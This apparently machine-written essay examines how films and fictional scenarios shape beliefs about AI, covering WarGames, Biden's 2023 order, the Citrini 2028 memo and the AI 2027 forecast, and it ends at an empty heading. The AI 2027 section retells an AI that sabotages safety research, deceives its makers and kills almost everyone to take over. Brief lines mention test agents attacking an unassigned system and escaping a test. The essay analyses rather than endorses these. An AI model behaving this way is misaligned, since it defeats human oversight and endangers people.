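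Most students did not expect the disasters they described. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic, while nearly everyone else thought it exaggerated something real. A few became more hopeful about AI because they thought films were unfairly negative. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real danger because it resembles a film.

Even students who avoided science fiction knew its plots. Three-quarters of the students said they disliked the genre, yet 50 of the 60 mentioned it unprompted. Seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them still brought it up. One man said *Terminator* had influenced him although he had never seen it.

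His remark also points to a weakness in surveys that compare fans with everyone else. If people who don't watch the films learn the same plots from jokes and conversations, the two groups could hold similar views even though science fiction had affected both. Brewer and Nader's surveys would then miss much of the influence. Interviews can't measure it either, because nobody knows what the students would have imagined without these films.

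Students interviewed after the release of ChatGPT relied less on films and more on their own experience of AI. They talked about misinformation, job losses and unfair decisions. But some thought rapid progress had made science fiction more believable. Greater familiarity with AI could therefore weaken films' influence on some people and strengthen it on others.

Vicsek and Pinter describe a long disagreement among researchers. Some think negative and simplistic films directly make the public more hostile to technology. Others, including Jenny Kitzinger, who studied British views of biotechnology, think most people can tell a film from a prediction. The studies of AI described above support Kitzinger's view more. Films give viewers examples to use when thinking about AI, but viewers do not simply adopt the fears they see on screen, and some groups of fans react differently from others.

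Several experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that popular stories polarise views of AI and distract people from its present problems. Their opinions are not evidence that this happens, and Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that headlines about extinction did not consistently distract people from those problems.

### Nobody has measured the effect on timelines

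No published study appears to have measured whether fiction changes when people expect AGI. Young and Carpenter asked about weapons, Brewer and colleagues about support for AI, and Nader and colleagues about what AI can do. A person's timeline can't be inferred from these answers, since someone who opposes AI may expect AGI in 2028 or never.

The students in Vicsek and Pinter's study came closest to giving dates. They typically placed the disasters they borrowed from films 100 to 200 years away, but those disasters were machine uprisings, not the arrival of AGI. A student could expect AI to do most office work by 2035 and still think that a war against robots, if it ever came, was at least a century away.

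Fiction could also shift people's beliefs about when AGI will arrive in either direction. A convincing film about a clever machine might make AGI feel close, while one that puts the same machine on a spaceship might make it seem as distant as interstellar travel. Many people have seen both kinds of film, so the effects could cancel out in survey results even if each film influenced its viewers.

Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who place danger in the far future will see less reason to act now. They cite the theory of psychological distance, but it did poorly in a replication by Calderon and colleagues. The early dates in Menon and Zhang's study also generally did not make people want more government action. The students may feel no urgency about killer robots mainly because they think such robots are unlikely, whatever the date.

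To test whether fiction affects when people expect AGI, researchers could randomly assign each participant a story in which AGI arrives in 2030, the same story set in 2080, or a story without AI. They would then ask everyone when they expect AGI and how suddenly they think society will change.

### How people learn from stories they know are invented

Telling people that a story is fiction may not stop it from influencing them. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, 2000) reports four experiments, with about 700 people, that tested this. In one story, a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping mall. The researchers told some readers that the story was true and others that it was fiction.

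In Green and Brock's experiments, labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference to how absorbed readers became or to what they believed afterwards. More absorbed readers held beliefs that matched the story more closely, and they noticed fewer parts that seemed false. When the instructions made absorption harder, the story persuaded readers less.

Markus Appel and Barbara Maleckar also found, in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion* (2012), that a story could persuade readers even if they didn't think it was true. "Paratext" means the information that surrounds a story, such as an introduction presenting it as fact or fiction.

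*Meta-Analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives* (Kurt Braddock and James Dillard, 2016) combined the results of many experiments. The correlation between exposure to a story and holding beliefs that matched it was 0.17, based on 37 comparisons with 7,376 people. For attitudes it was 0.19. These effects are small. A correlation of 0.17 means that if one person who had been exposed to the story and one who had not were picked at random, the first would agree with it more about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

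Braddock and Dillard got mixed results when they compared fiction with true stories. The label "fiction" may therefore make some stories slightly less persuasive, even though Green and Brock's readers mostly ignored it. Braddock and Dillard's average covers many subjects, so we can't use it to estimate how much a particular film would change beliefs about AI.

Readers often learn sensibly from stories they know are invented. A novelist who invents a surgeon usually describes a real kind of operation, so readers assume that the operation works roughly as described, even though they know the surgeon never existed. They are misled when the author has invented the background too, because nothing in the story marks which parts are true.

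Absorption in a story makes such mistakes harder to catch. Someone who reads an article claiming that AI will turn on its makers can ask for evidence, but someone watching a film with that plot may never question the idea. The viewer is wondering whether the heroine will reach the power switch in time, and the film doesn't present the idea as a claim to agree or disagree with.

If viewers treat a film's names and dates as invented but accept its background as realistic, films may affect beliefs about takeoff speed more than beliefs about timelines. Few people would expect AGI in 2029 because a film was set then, but after many films in which a machine becomes self-aware and attacks within hours, they might assume that powerful AI behaves this way. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would be worth including in the experiment described above.

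Markus Appel and his co-authors have shown that a single film can change how people think about a technology. They randomly assigned people to watch either a feature film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a different film. Those who saw the robot film understood more clearly what humanoid robots are. Appel and his co-authors see this as one way science fiction makes unfamiliar machines less disconcerting.

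Stories can also change opinions that researchers don't think to measure. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, though not on fiction about AI in particular. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. If dystopias about AI work the same way, they might increase support for drastic measures without changing people's fear of AI or when they expect AGI.

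### Whether people read science fiction less carefully

A story's genre may affect how much effort readers put into reading it. Chris Gavaler and Dan Johnson tested this in *The Genre Effect* (2017), with about 150 readers. In one version of a short text, a man walks into a diner where people know he has insulted the town. In the other, he walks into the galley of a space station full of humans, aliens and androids. The plot and character relationships are otherwise the same.

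Readers of the space station version made less effort to work out what the characters were thinking and feeling. They also understood the text less well and thought it had less literary merit. Gavaler and Johnson suggest that readers who expect science fiction to be simple read it less carefully and miss any complexity in it.

Prejudice against the genre may not be the whole explanation, however, because extra aliens and androids also give readers more to keep track of. In *The Literary Genre Effect* (2019), Gavaler and Johnson changed a single word, so that a character was either a daughter or a robot. The quality of the writing mattered more than what readers expected of the genre, so the presence of a robot does not automatically make people read carelessly.

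The first experiment suggests that if a scenario about AGI includes talking robots and glowing machines, an official might skim past its argument about why AI developers would cut corners. But careless reading doesn't always make a text less persuasive, because a reader who skims a bad argument may miss its flaw. Gavaler and Johnson measured readers' effort and understanding, not whether they came to believe that the events could happen.

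Green and Brock's readers had the text in front of them. A critic who calls a forecast "science fiction", as Yann LeCun did with AI taking over the world, is usually speaking to people who have not read it and so can't become absorbed in it. Green and Brock's results therefore offer little reassurance that the label is harmless. Vicsek and Pinter's interviews suggest that the label could make a danger seem less serious, but testing this would require an experiment that uses it with some readers and not others.

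### Why a film is not evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has warned since the 2000s that superintelligence could destroy humanity, objects to using films as evidence, even films that seem to support his warning. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, people often mentioned *Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They knew the films were invented, but discussed them like past cases that showed what AI does.

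The events in *Terminator* are not evidence about AI in the way that ten real revolutions are evidence about revolutions, because a screenwriter made them up and could have chosen different ones. Yudkowsky adds that a storyteller can't present a range of possibilities with a probability for each. The plot needs one definite course of events, and its details make it more vivid but less likely. The writer also has to keep the audience interested, which favours some futures regardless of how probable they are.

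Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, an observation should raise someone's estimate that a claim is true only if that observation is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The example below uses invented numbers and starts with a person who sees a 10% chance that advanced AI would try to seize power.

| What the person learns | Chance of learning this if AI would try to seize power | Chance if it would not | New estimate |
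|---|---|---|---|
| A studio has made a film about an AI takeover | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| The same, if screenwriters have a little insight into AI | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |
| AI agents in a test attacked a computer system nobody told them to attack | 60% | 20% | 25% |

Studios will make films about AI takeovers either way, because audiences enjoy them, so even a very frightening one barely changes the estimate. An incident in a real test can change it a lot, although people may disagree about the right numbers for the third row, as LeCun and Amodei do about the attack on Hugging Face.

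Defenders of science fiction can accept all this and reply that people must think of a possibility before they can estimate its probability, and that fiction can help them think of it. Someone who has always assumed that a computer does what its owner wants may first realise that this could go wrong when they see a film in which it does. The film gives them a question to investigate, although it doesn't show that the danger is likely. Several of Vicsek and Pinter's students valued science fiction in this way, as a thought experiment about control and dependence.

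That reply is sound, but Yudkowsky answers part of it. He argues that a film shows one possibility out of a huge number, and people tend to start from it and adjust. They ask whether AI will rebel like Skynet, decide that it probably won't, and settle on a milder rebellion. They may never consider a future in which AI doesn't hate anyone and does harm because people gave it the wrong goal. The Hungarian students' bad futures, full of uprisings and machine dictators, fit this pattern well.

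Discussing films can lead people to consider AI dangers that the films don't show. Before their survey, Nader and colleagues showed clips from *Terminator 2* and other films to focus groups in Texas and asked whether such disasters were a reasonable worry. One participant thought a real catastrophe would look nothing like the films. The participant said a superintelligent AI that was brilliant in one way and extremely stupid in another might destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. Many AI safety researchers take this danger more seriously than a robot war.

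The same logic applies to people who reject forecasts because they sound like films. If a studio would have made *Terminator* whether or not AI was dangerous, the film's existence is not evidence for or against the danger. A person who hears that AI agents have broken out of a test can be reminded of Skynet and still ask what is in the agents' logs.

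## Films and a fictional memo that reached presidents and investors

A film can affect policy without changing most viewers' opinions if one of the viewers is the president. Ronald Reagan and Joe Biden each watched a thriller about a dangerous computer and later signed an order on a related subject. In February 2026, investors sold shares the day after a small research firm published a fictional memo written as if from 2028. Journalists have credited both films and the memo with real effects, but in each case other causes were already present.

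### *WarGames* and the computer security directive of 1984

In *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a teenager looking for new computer games breaks into the system at NORAD, the military command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and almost starts a nuclear war. President Reagan saw the film and brought it up at a meeting with defence experts that month. MEL Magazine describes him putting down his index cards, asking whether anyone else had seen it, and retelling the plot while his listeners tried not to smirk. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey promised to find out, and a week later he told Reagan that the problem was "much worse than you think".

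According to Kaplan (2016), a journalist who has written a history of cyberwar, Reagan's question set off a series of memos and studies across the government. Fifteen months later, in September 1984, the president signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of telecommunications and computer systems. It was the first presidential directive on cybersecurity, according to *Let's play Global Thermonuclear War* (2016), a MetaFilter forum post about the film's influence.

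The order of events supports Kaplan's account, but he published it 33 years later. MEL Magazine gives the exchange with Vessey in almost the same words, so it probably draws on Kaplan and is not independent confirmation. The directive is on record, but the claim that a film led to it depends much more on one journalist's reconstruction.

Some people already knew about the danger. Vessey must have found some of them, since he learned within a week that the problem was worse than the film suggested. One engineer, Willis Ware, had worried about the security of computer networks long before *WarGames*, and he advised its screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes. His warning therefore reached the president through the film. Without it, a real break-in would probably have forced the government to act eventually. Reagan's question seems to have made the government act sooner, though nobody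 can say by how many years.

*WarGames* is set in its own time, so it could not have taught Reagan when a future event would happen. He asked whether a break-in was possible and learned that it already was. Experts could check this new belief about a present danger by examining the government's own computers, but nobody could have checked a prediction about AGI that way.

The film also depicts a second danger, closer to the fears of 2026. The NORAD computer plays out nuclear wars by itself and tries to launch real missiles because it can't tell the game from a real war. Reagan could have asked whether a machine might start a war on its own, but Kaplan thinks his question was about break-ins, and the directive dealt with computer security.

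### *Mission: Impossible* and the executive order of 2023

The villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, released in July 2023, is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Biden watched the film one weekend at Camp David. On 30 October he signed an executive order that, among other things, required the developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government.

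The link between the film and the order comes from Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden. In Fortune's report on the order (2023), Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Two days later, another Fortune article went further than Reed had, claiming that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. Reed's remark suggests that Biden was already worried before he saw the film.

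The government had also been working on AI for at least a year:

- In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI executive order delivered* treats as the start of the administration's approach to AI.
- In spring 2023 Reed was already in charge of AI strategy. He invited Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two of Harris's colleagues to the White House, according to *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*.
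- In the months before the order, Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings and his Cabinet at two more, as Fortune also reported. Biden questioned technology executives and campaigners as well.

At the signing, Vice President Kamala Harris said that she and Biden had begun holding meetings about AI before generative AI attracted the world's attention (*Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, Biden, 2023). She had a political reason to claim foresight, but the Blueprint supports her account.

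Without the film, Biden would almost certainly have signed much the same order at much the same time. The film may have made him more determined. A few days before the signing, he let a 30-minute meeting about the order run to 70 minutes, even though he was also dealing with a mass shooting and a war. But he had also heard a physicist explain how AI might help us understand the origins of the universe, and a scientist describe how it could model extreme floods, so we can't tell from the meeting's length which of these was on his mind.

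Reed also didn't mention dates. He described the president as having more to worry about, not as expecting powerful AI sooner. The anecdote spread because it is a good story, and an aide has a reason to tell it if he wants the public to see the president as curious and human.

### A memo dated June 2028

The third work is much more specific about time. On Sunday, 22 February 2026, Citrini (2026), a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", based on an idea by the investor Alap Shah. At the top, Citrini crossed out the real date and wrote 30 June 2028. The rest imitates the firm's ordinary memos to investors, with invented news headlines and a history of the imagined crash.

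| Imagined date | Events in the memo |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 to autumn 2026 | Coding agents let companies build software they used to rent. Suppliers have to cut prices, then staff. |
| Early 2027 | Agents shop on people's behalf. They find cheaper rivals to delivery apps and avoid card fees of 2–3%. |
| During 2027 | Professionals who lose their jobs take worse ones. A product manager who earned $180,000 now drives for Uber and earns $45,000. |
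| September to November 2027 | The software firm Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan. Losses on such loans spread to life insurers, and the stock market crashes. |
| June 2028 | Unemployment is 10.2%. The S&P 500 share index is 38% below its October 2026 peak, and house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year. |

These events form a loop. Companies dismiss workers and spend part of the savings on AI, which replaces more workers. The dismissed workers buy less, so other companies earn less and cut more jobs to protect their profits. Citrini calls this a "negative feedback loop with no natural brake". Engineers would call it positive feedback, because each round makes the next one stronger.

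In Citrini's memo, falling sales make companies spend more on AI because it lets them cut labor costs. In an ordinary recession, they would invest less, which should slow AI down. In the memo's example, a company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. The worse its sales, the more it wants to replace more employees with AI.

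Citrini says at the start that the memo is "a scenario, not a prediction", meant to prepare investors for unlikely but very bad outcomes. At the end, it reminds readers that they are in February 2026 and says it is certain that some of these events won't happen, but "equally certain that machine intelligence will continue to accelerate". The disclaimer therefore applies to the plot but not to its main premise. A reader who knows that the Zendesk default is invented may still accept that AI will improve fast enough to cause such a default, much as readers in experiments on fiction learned from stories they knew were untrue.

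The firm does not seem to have expected a crash. In its regular outlook earlier that winter, it predicted that AI would raise productivity, lift company profits and support the stock market during 2026. That prediction is consistent with the memo, in which shares rise until October, but also with the firm seeing the collapse as a remote danger. Some newspapers presented the scenario as something close to a forecast, as in the Asia Business Daily's headline *S&P 500 Index May Drop 38% in Two Years*. The headline also made the fall look bigger than it is, because in the memo the index climbs to nearly 8,000 before losing 38% from that peak.

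### The Monday after

On Monday, 23 February, the Dow Jones index fell 822 points, or 1.7%, while the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Nasdaq 1.1%. Kanchwala (2026), in *AI Set To Devastate White-Collar Jobs & Spark Economic Spiral*, wrote that the memo "directly contributed" to the fall. The software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%, and IBM lost 13%, according to Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*. TRT Haber's *Yapay Zeka'nın geleceği raporu, finans devlerinin hisselerini vurdu* reported a 6.6% fall for DoorDash, a delivery app that Citrini made its "poster child" for disruption. Visa, Mastercard, ServiceNow and Blackstone also appeared in the memo and fell sharply, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in GoLocalProv's *U.S.: Dow Plummets, It May Have Been Caused By One AI Warning*.

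The Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat counted more than 22 million views of the memo on X, where it had been shared by Michael Burry, the investor who later called the appeals for an AI slowdown self-serving. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the market dip might be the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

Investors also had other reasons to sell. A fund that tracks software shares had already lost about 24% since the start of the year, and hedge funds had made around $24 billion by betting against such shares. TRT Haber also mentions uncertainty about American trade policy. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* argues that so many people had bought AI-related shares at high prices that any plausible bad story could have made them take their profits. *‘A feedback loop with no brake’* describes the memo as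 the latest in a series of AI scares. A *Wall Street Journal* headline quoted in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls the investors "already wary".

The best evidence that the memo affected share prices is which companies fell. Card networks, a delivery app and a private investment firm have little in common except that Citrini described AI ruining all of them, and a general fear of AI would not obviously have hit them on the same day. But IBM fell about twice as far as DoorDash, the memo's main example, so something else was probably also driving down technology shares. A researcher could test the memo's effect by comparing each company in it with a close competitor that Citrini left out. If DoorDash fell and similar apps did not, that would be strong evidence that the memo was a cause.

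Software shares might well have fallen that Monday even without the memo, but Visa, Mastercard and DoorDash would probably have fallen less. Citrini took a fear that investors already had and applied it to companies they had worried about less. DoorDash's co-founder, Andy Fang, did not dispute the danger, saying that the ground was shifting and that the industry had to adapt to shopping by AI agents.

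### How much investors' beliefs changed

A small change in investors' beliefs would be enough to explain these falls. Suppose shares would lose 38% of their value if Citrini's scenario came true. If investors became 2.6 percentage points more confident in it, for example by raising their estimate from 5% to 7.6%, the S&P 500 should fall by about 1%, as it did. If shares would lose only 25%, confidence would have to rise by four points. DoorDash's 6.6% fall would require a rise of less than seven points if the scenario would make its shares worthless. These estimates of the rise in confidence are probably too high, because they assume that the memo caused the whole of each fall.

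Some investors may not have believed the memo. A trader who finds the crash of 2027 ridiculous but expects nervous readers to sell DoorDash shares on Monday morning can make money by selling first. If enough traders think this way, a story can move a share price without convincing any of them.

Prices also can't show whether investors changed their minds about timing. The memo does include a timeline, in which the best AI systems are "substantially smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" by June 2028 and have transformed the American economy in about two years, far faster than electricity did. An investor who moved the expected disruption of DoorDash from 2035 to 2027 would pay less for the shares, because the company would have fewer good years left. An investor who kept the same date but thought the disruption more likely or more damaging would also pay less. To tell these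 investors apart, someone would have had to ask them when they expected the disruption, both before and after they read the memo.

### What the critics objected to

Many of the replies to the memo were insults. The economics blogger Noah Smith called it a "scary bedtime story", and Neil Wilson of Saxo Capital Markets called it "doomsday porn", according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called it "science fiction", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026). Citrini had said that the memo described an imaginary future, so these labels don't identify a mistake in it, and they might discourage people from looking for one.

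Other critics criticized the memo's economics. Tyler Cowen, an economist and blogger, said very little of it rested on sound macroeconomics. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal. Its main charge, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), was that the memo showed ignorance of how the wider economy works.

The memo's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary people, has a weakness. When a company sells what it produces, somebody receives the money. If workers receive less, the owners of AI systems receive more, and they will spend or invest at least some of it. These owners buy luxuries, even if, as Citrini jokes, machines don't. AI agents that cut card fees and estate agents' commissions also leave households with more money for other things.

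These effects may not be enough to prevent the crash. Rich owners usually save more of each extra dollar than workers do. A sudden change could also bankrupt borrowers before spending had time to shift, even if the economy would have adjusted to the same change over twenty years. The crash therefore depends heavily on how quickly companies adopt AI, and a reader who expects slow adoption could reject it while accepting everything Citrini says about AI's future abilities.

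The economist Claudia Sahm disputed a different step, arguing that events like these would lead to large-scale government intervention, not an unchecked collapse. Citrini had already addressed this objection in the memo. In its scenario, tax revenue falls just as more people need help, lower interest rates can't make human work valuable again, and the parties argue over two bills while protesters block the entrances of AI companies. Citrini acknowledges that the government ran deficits of 15% during the Covid pandemic, but says everyone understood that those were temporary.

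Sahm has the stronger argument. In the memo, unemployment is above 10% by June 2028, a few months before a presidential election, and few politicians would want to face voters having done nothing. Congress stays deadlocked in the memo because its crisis depends on the deadlock. But her objection doesn't apply to the earlier steps, because sending money to people who have lost their jobs doesn't prevent the job losses.

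In February 2026, FXStreet pointed out that there was no hard evidence of an approaching rise in unemployment. That is a fair reply to anyone who read the memo as a forecast for that spring, but a weaker objection to the memo's actual story, in which the headline figures also look healthy in 2026 and the collapse comes a year later.

People can now bet on the scenario. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* describes a prediction market that pays out if at least three of five economic conditions occur before July 2028, including unemployment above 10% and a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500. The market leaves out the Uber driver, the protesters and the Zendesk loan, and keeps a claim that can turn out to be wrong. But the unemployment and stock market conditions are purely economic, so a war or an ordinary banking crisis could cause them even if AI played no part.

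Citrini and Shah's memo describes two bills. One would support displaced workers, partly through a tax on the computing that AI uses, and the other would give the public a share of AI's profits. Citrini and Shah did not use their early date to argue for slower AI development. Shah told Bloomberg TV that the market's reaction was bigger than he expected, and suggested taxing AI companies' exceptional profits to make up for the harm to workers.

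## AI 2027, a forecast written as a story

Citrini called its memo a scenario and not a prediction. Ten months earlier, in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues had published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI systems take over AI research, reach superintelligence by the end of 2027 and, in one of two endings, kill almost everyone in 2030. The writers said that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that the story was "not a recommendation or exhortation". Readers can therefore judge it as a forecast, even though it looks like fiction.

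### How the authors wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024. In 2021 he wrote a shorter story about AI up to 2026, in which he anticipated training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports. *AI 2027* acknowledges that he got many other things wrong. He had meant to continue the story as far as AGI, but lost his nerve.

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen, the founder of the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

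The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland told AXRP that Alexander spent much less time on the project than the others but probably contributed a lot to its success. Lifland also said a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and people are more likely to read it to the end. Those are good reasons to write a story if you want an audience, but they don't make the forecast more accurate.

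### From coding agents to superintelligence

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research, so that each model helps build the next. The table lists the main steps from the part of the text that a reader named Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | Speed of progress on algorithms, compared with people working alone |
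|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 codes well but fails at long tasks | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any human | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research | 50 times |

A figure of 10 means OpenBrain makes ten weeks' worth of progress on algorithms every week. But better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so in June 2027 AI overall improves about five times as fast as normal.

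In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. AI 2027 estimates that this labour makes progress on algorithms only four times as fast, because the copies have to wait for computers to run their experiments and still lack "research taste", the judgement to pick experiments worth running.

The most important assumption is how much AI speeds up AI research after March. AI 2027 estimates that human researchers alone would need about 42 months to get from an AI that codes better than anyone to one that does all AI research better than anyone. It assumes that AI speeds this work up by a factor that rises from 5 to 25 along the way and averages about 10, which cuts the time to about four months. If the factor stayed at 5, this step would take more than eight months, and without any help from AI it would last until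 autumn 2030.

In the story, AI reaches superintelligence in December 2027, about a year after it could do most of a research engineer's job. "AI 2027" says this progress could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. A note can give that range, but a plot can only show one speed, and readers are much more likely to remember the plot.

### Two endings

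In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, which leaves China only a few months behind. Later that year, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest AI is misaligned and sabotaging research meant to make it safe. Someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company executives and government officials then votes on whether to carry on or slow down.

If they carry on, the AI designs successors that share its goals and not the company's. Politicians and companies come to depend on it, and robots build factories that build more robots. China and the United States agree to hand power to a joint AI meant to respect both sides, without knowing that neither country's AI is loyal to its makers. In 2030, once the joint AI is sure it can survive without people, it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

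If OpenBrain slows down, it spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI. The new method works, although nobody has time to test it properly. The later treaty with China turns out well because the American AI is trustworthy.

Lifland said the team added the hopeful ending partly to find out what success would require and partly to keep readers from thinking the team was certain of disaster. They tried for some time to write a version in which people slow down long enough to solve the problem without relying on luck, but gave up because they could not make the international politics believable. Even the hopeful ending depends on the new method working almost at once, which suggests that a short pause has limits. The team's failure to write the slower version is weaker evidence that a long slowdown is impossible, because five writers may fail to imagine an agreement that diplomats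 could reach.

### Why the story is set in 2027

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when the team started writing and 2028 by the time they published. The five authors' median dates for an AI that could do all of a company's coding ranged from 2028 to 2030, although each thought the most likely single year was 2027 or 2028.

They kept the dates in the story anyway. Lifland explained that moving events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. A forecaster can easily change a number in a table, but changing the dates in a story means moving the thefts, votes and elections together, so the format made the forecast harder to update even before anyone had read it.

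In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note to the top of its page saying that its writers did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians were later. By then the story had been online for more than seven months under a title that gave one year and no probability.

### The curve behind the date

AI 2027 uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete to support its forecast of a superhuman coder in March 2027. It starts with tasks that take a person 30 minutes and assumes that AI will manage tasks twice as long after four months, with each later doubling taking 15% less time than the one before. To count as superhuman, the coder must succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person slightly more than a year.

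A working year has about 2,000 hours, so AI would have to double its task length about 12 times to handle a year's work. If each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, this takes 23 months, and the superhuman coder arrives in early 2027. If every doubling took four months, it would take four years and the date would be 2029. The date therefore depends almost entirely on the 15% figure, which nobody could measure. With that figure, the curve also reaches tasks of infinite length after 27 months, which may be a reasonable description of an AI that never gets stuck.

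AI 2027 gave three reasons for expecting the length of tasks AI can do to double faster over time. People seem to find the step from one-month to two-month tasks smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. AI would also help with AI research, and task lengths had already been growing faster since 2024. The last reason is the weakest, because one speedup doesn't show that growth will keep speeding up.

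A critic who posts as titotal found several mistakes in the model, and the authors accepted some of them. They agreed that a graph they had posted on Twitter did not show a typical run of their model in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. They dropped an argument for faster doublings that relied on the gap between the models companies release and those they use internally. They defended their guess about the highest score AI could reach on one of the tests as better than fitting no curve at all. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model as one reason.

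By August 2026 the group had doubts about the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it had "huge weaknesses" because nobody knows what task length an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, and people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will keep getting faster. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies and extend that trend.

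The change of method hardly altered their dates. This may be because several kinds of evidence agree, or because the team's expectations never depended much on the model. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning and did not determine the story, apart from the spacing between some milestones. If so, the model gives the story less support than readers might assume from its equations, so a mistake in the model also does less damage to the story than critics might hope.

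### Later, then sooner

Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts changed far more before *AI 2027* was published than after. In 2018 his median forecast was roughly 2070, and by the end of 2022 it was 2027, according to the AI Futures Project. The table shows his later forecasts. Its rows refer to different achievements, so the gaps between the dates don't measure exactly how far his views moved.

| When | Forecast |
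|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI is 2028. |
| January 2026 | His median for AGI is December 2030. |
| April 2026 | His median for an AI that companies would rather keep than all their human programmers moves from late 2029 to mid-2028. |
| August 2026 | He gives a 50% chance that before 2029 AI will do research better than a company's whole human staff. |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the group's latest forecast think that this will probably happen in 2027. |

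In January 2026 many newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* is a typical headline. In Hungary, Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026; "AI isn't developing fast enough, the end of the world must be postponed") reported that AI could improve itself in the early 2030s "at the earliest". But that date was Kokotajlo's median forecast, so he saw about an even chance that it would happen sooner.

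Other reports confused Lifland's forecast with Kokotajlo's. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of the *Guardian*'s article, gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. That figure probably came from Lifland, since the group complains that the *Guardian* and other papers mistook the default forecast on its website, which used his settings, for Kokotajlo's opinion.

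His dates began to move earlier again within three months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that new models had continued the fast trend in task length. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he now thought an automated programmer would need to handle tasks one year long, instead of three. After the November forecast, the headline of 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) told Chinese readers that the former OpenAI researcher had changed his tune, but the article warned that one of the main numbers behind that forecast was a guess.

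### How the authors graded themselves

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the story's pace and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%, and the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%.

At 65% of the story's pace, its 33 months of events would take about 51 months, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. That is still much earlier than most AI researchers expected in 2023.

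The AI 2027 forecasters have published their mistakes more openly than most, but they also chose what to count and how to average it. Averaging by category put progress at 58–66% of the predicted pace, while weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures, so they don't seem to have picked the most flattering ones. Their judgment of the predictions without numbers is harder to trust, because forecasters can easily read the news as confirming their own vague predictions.

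### The evidence of November 2026

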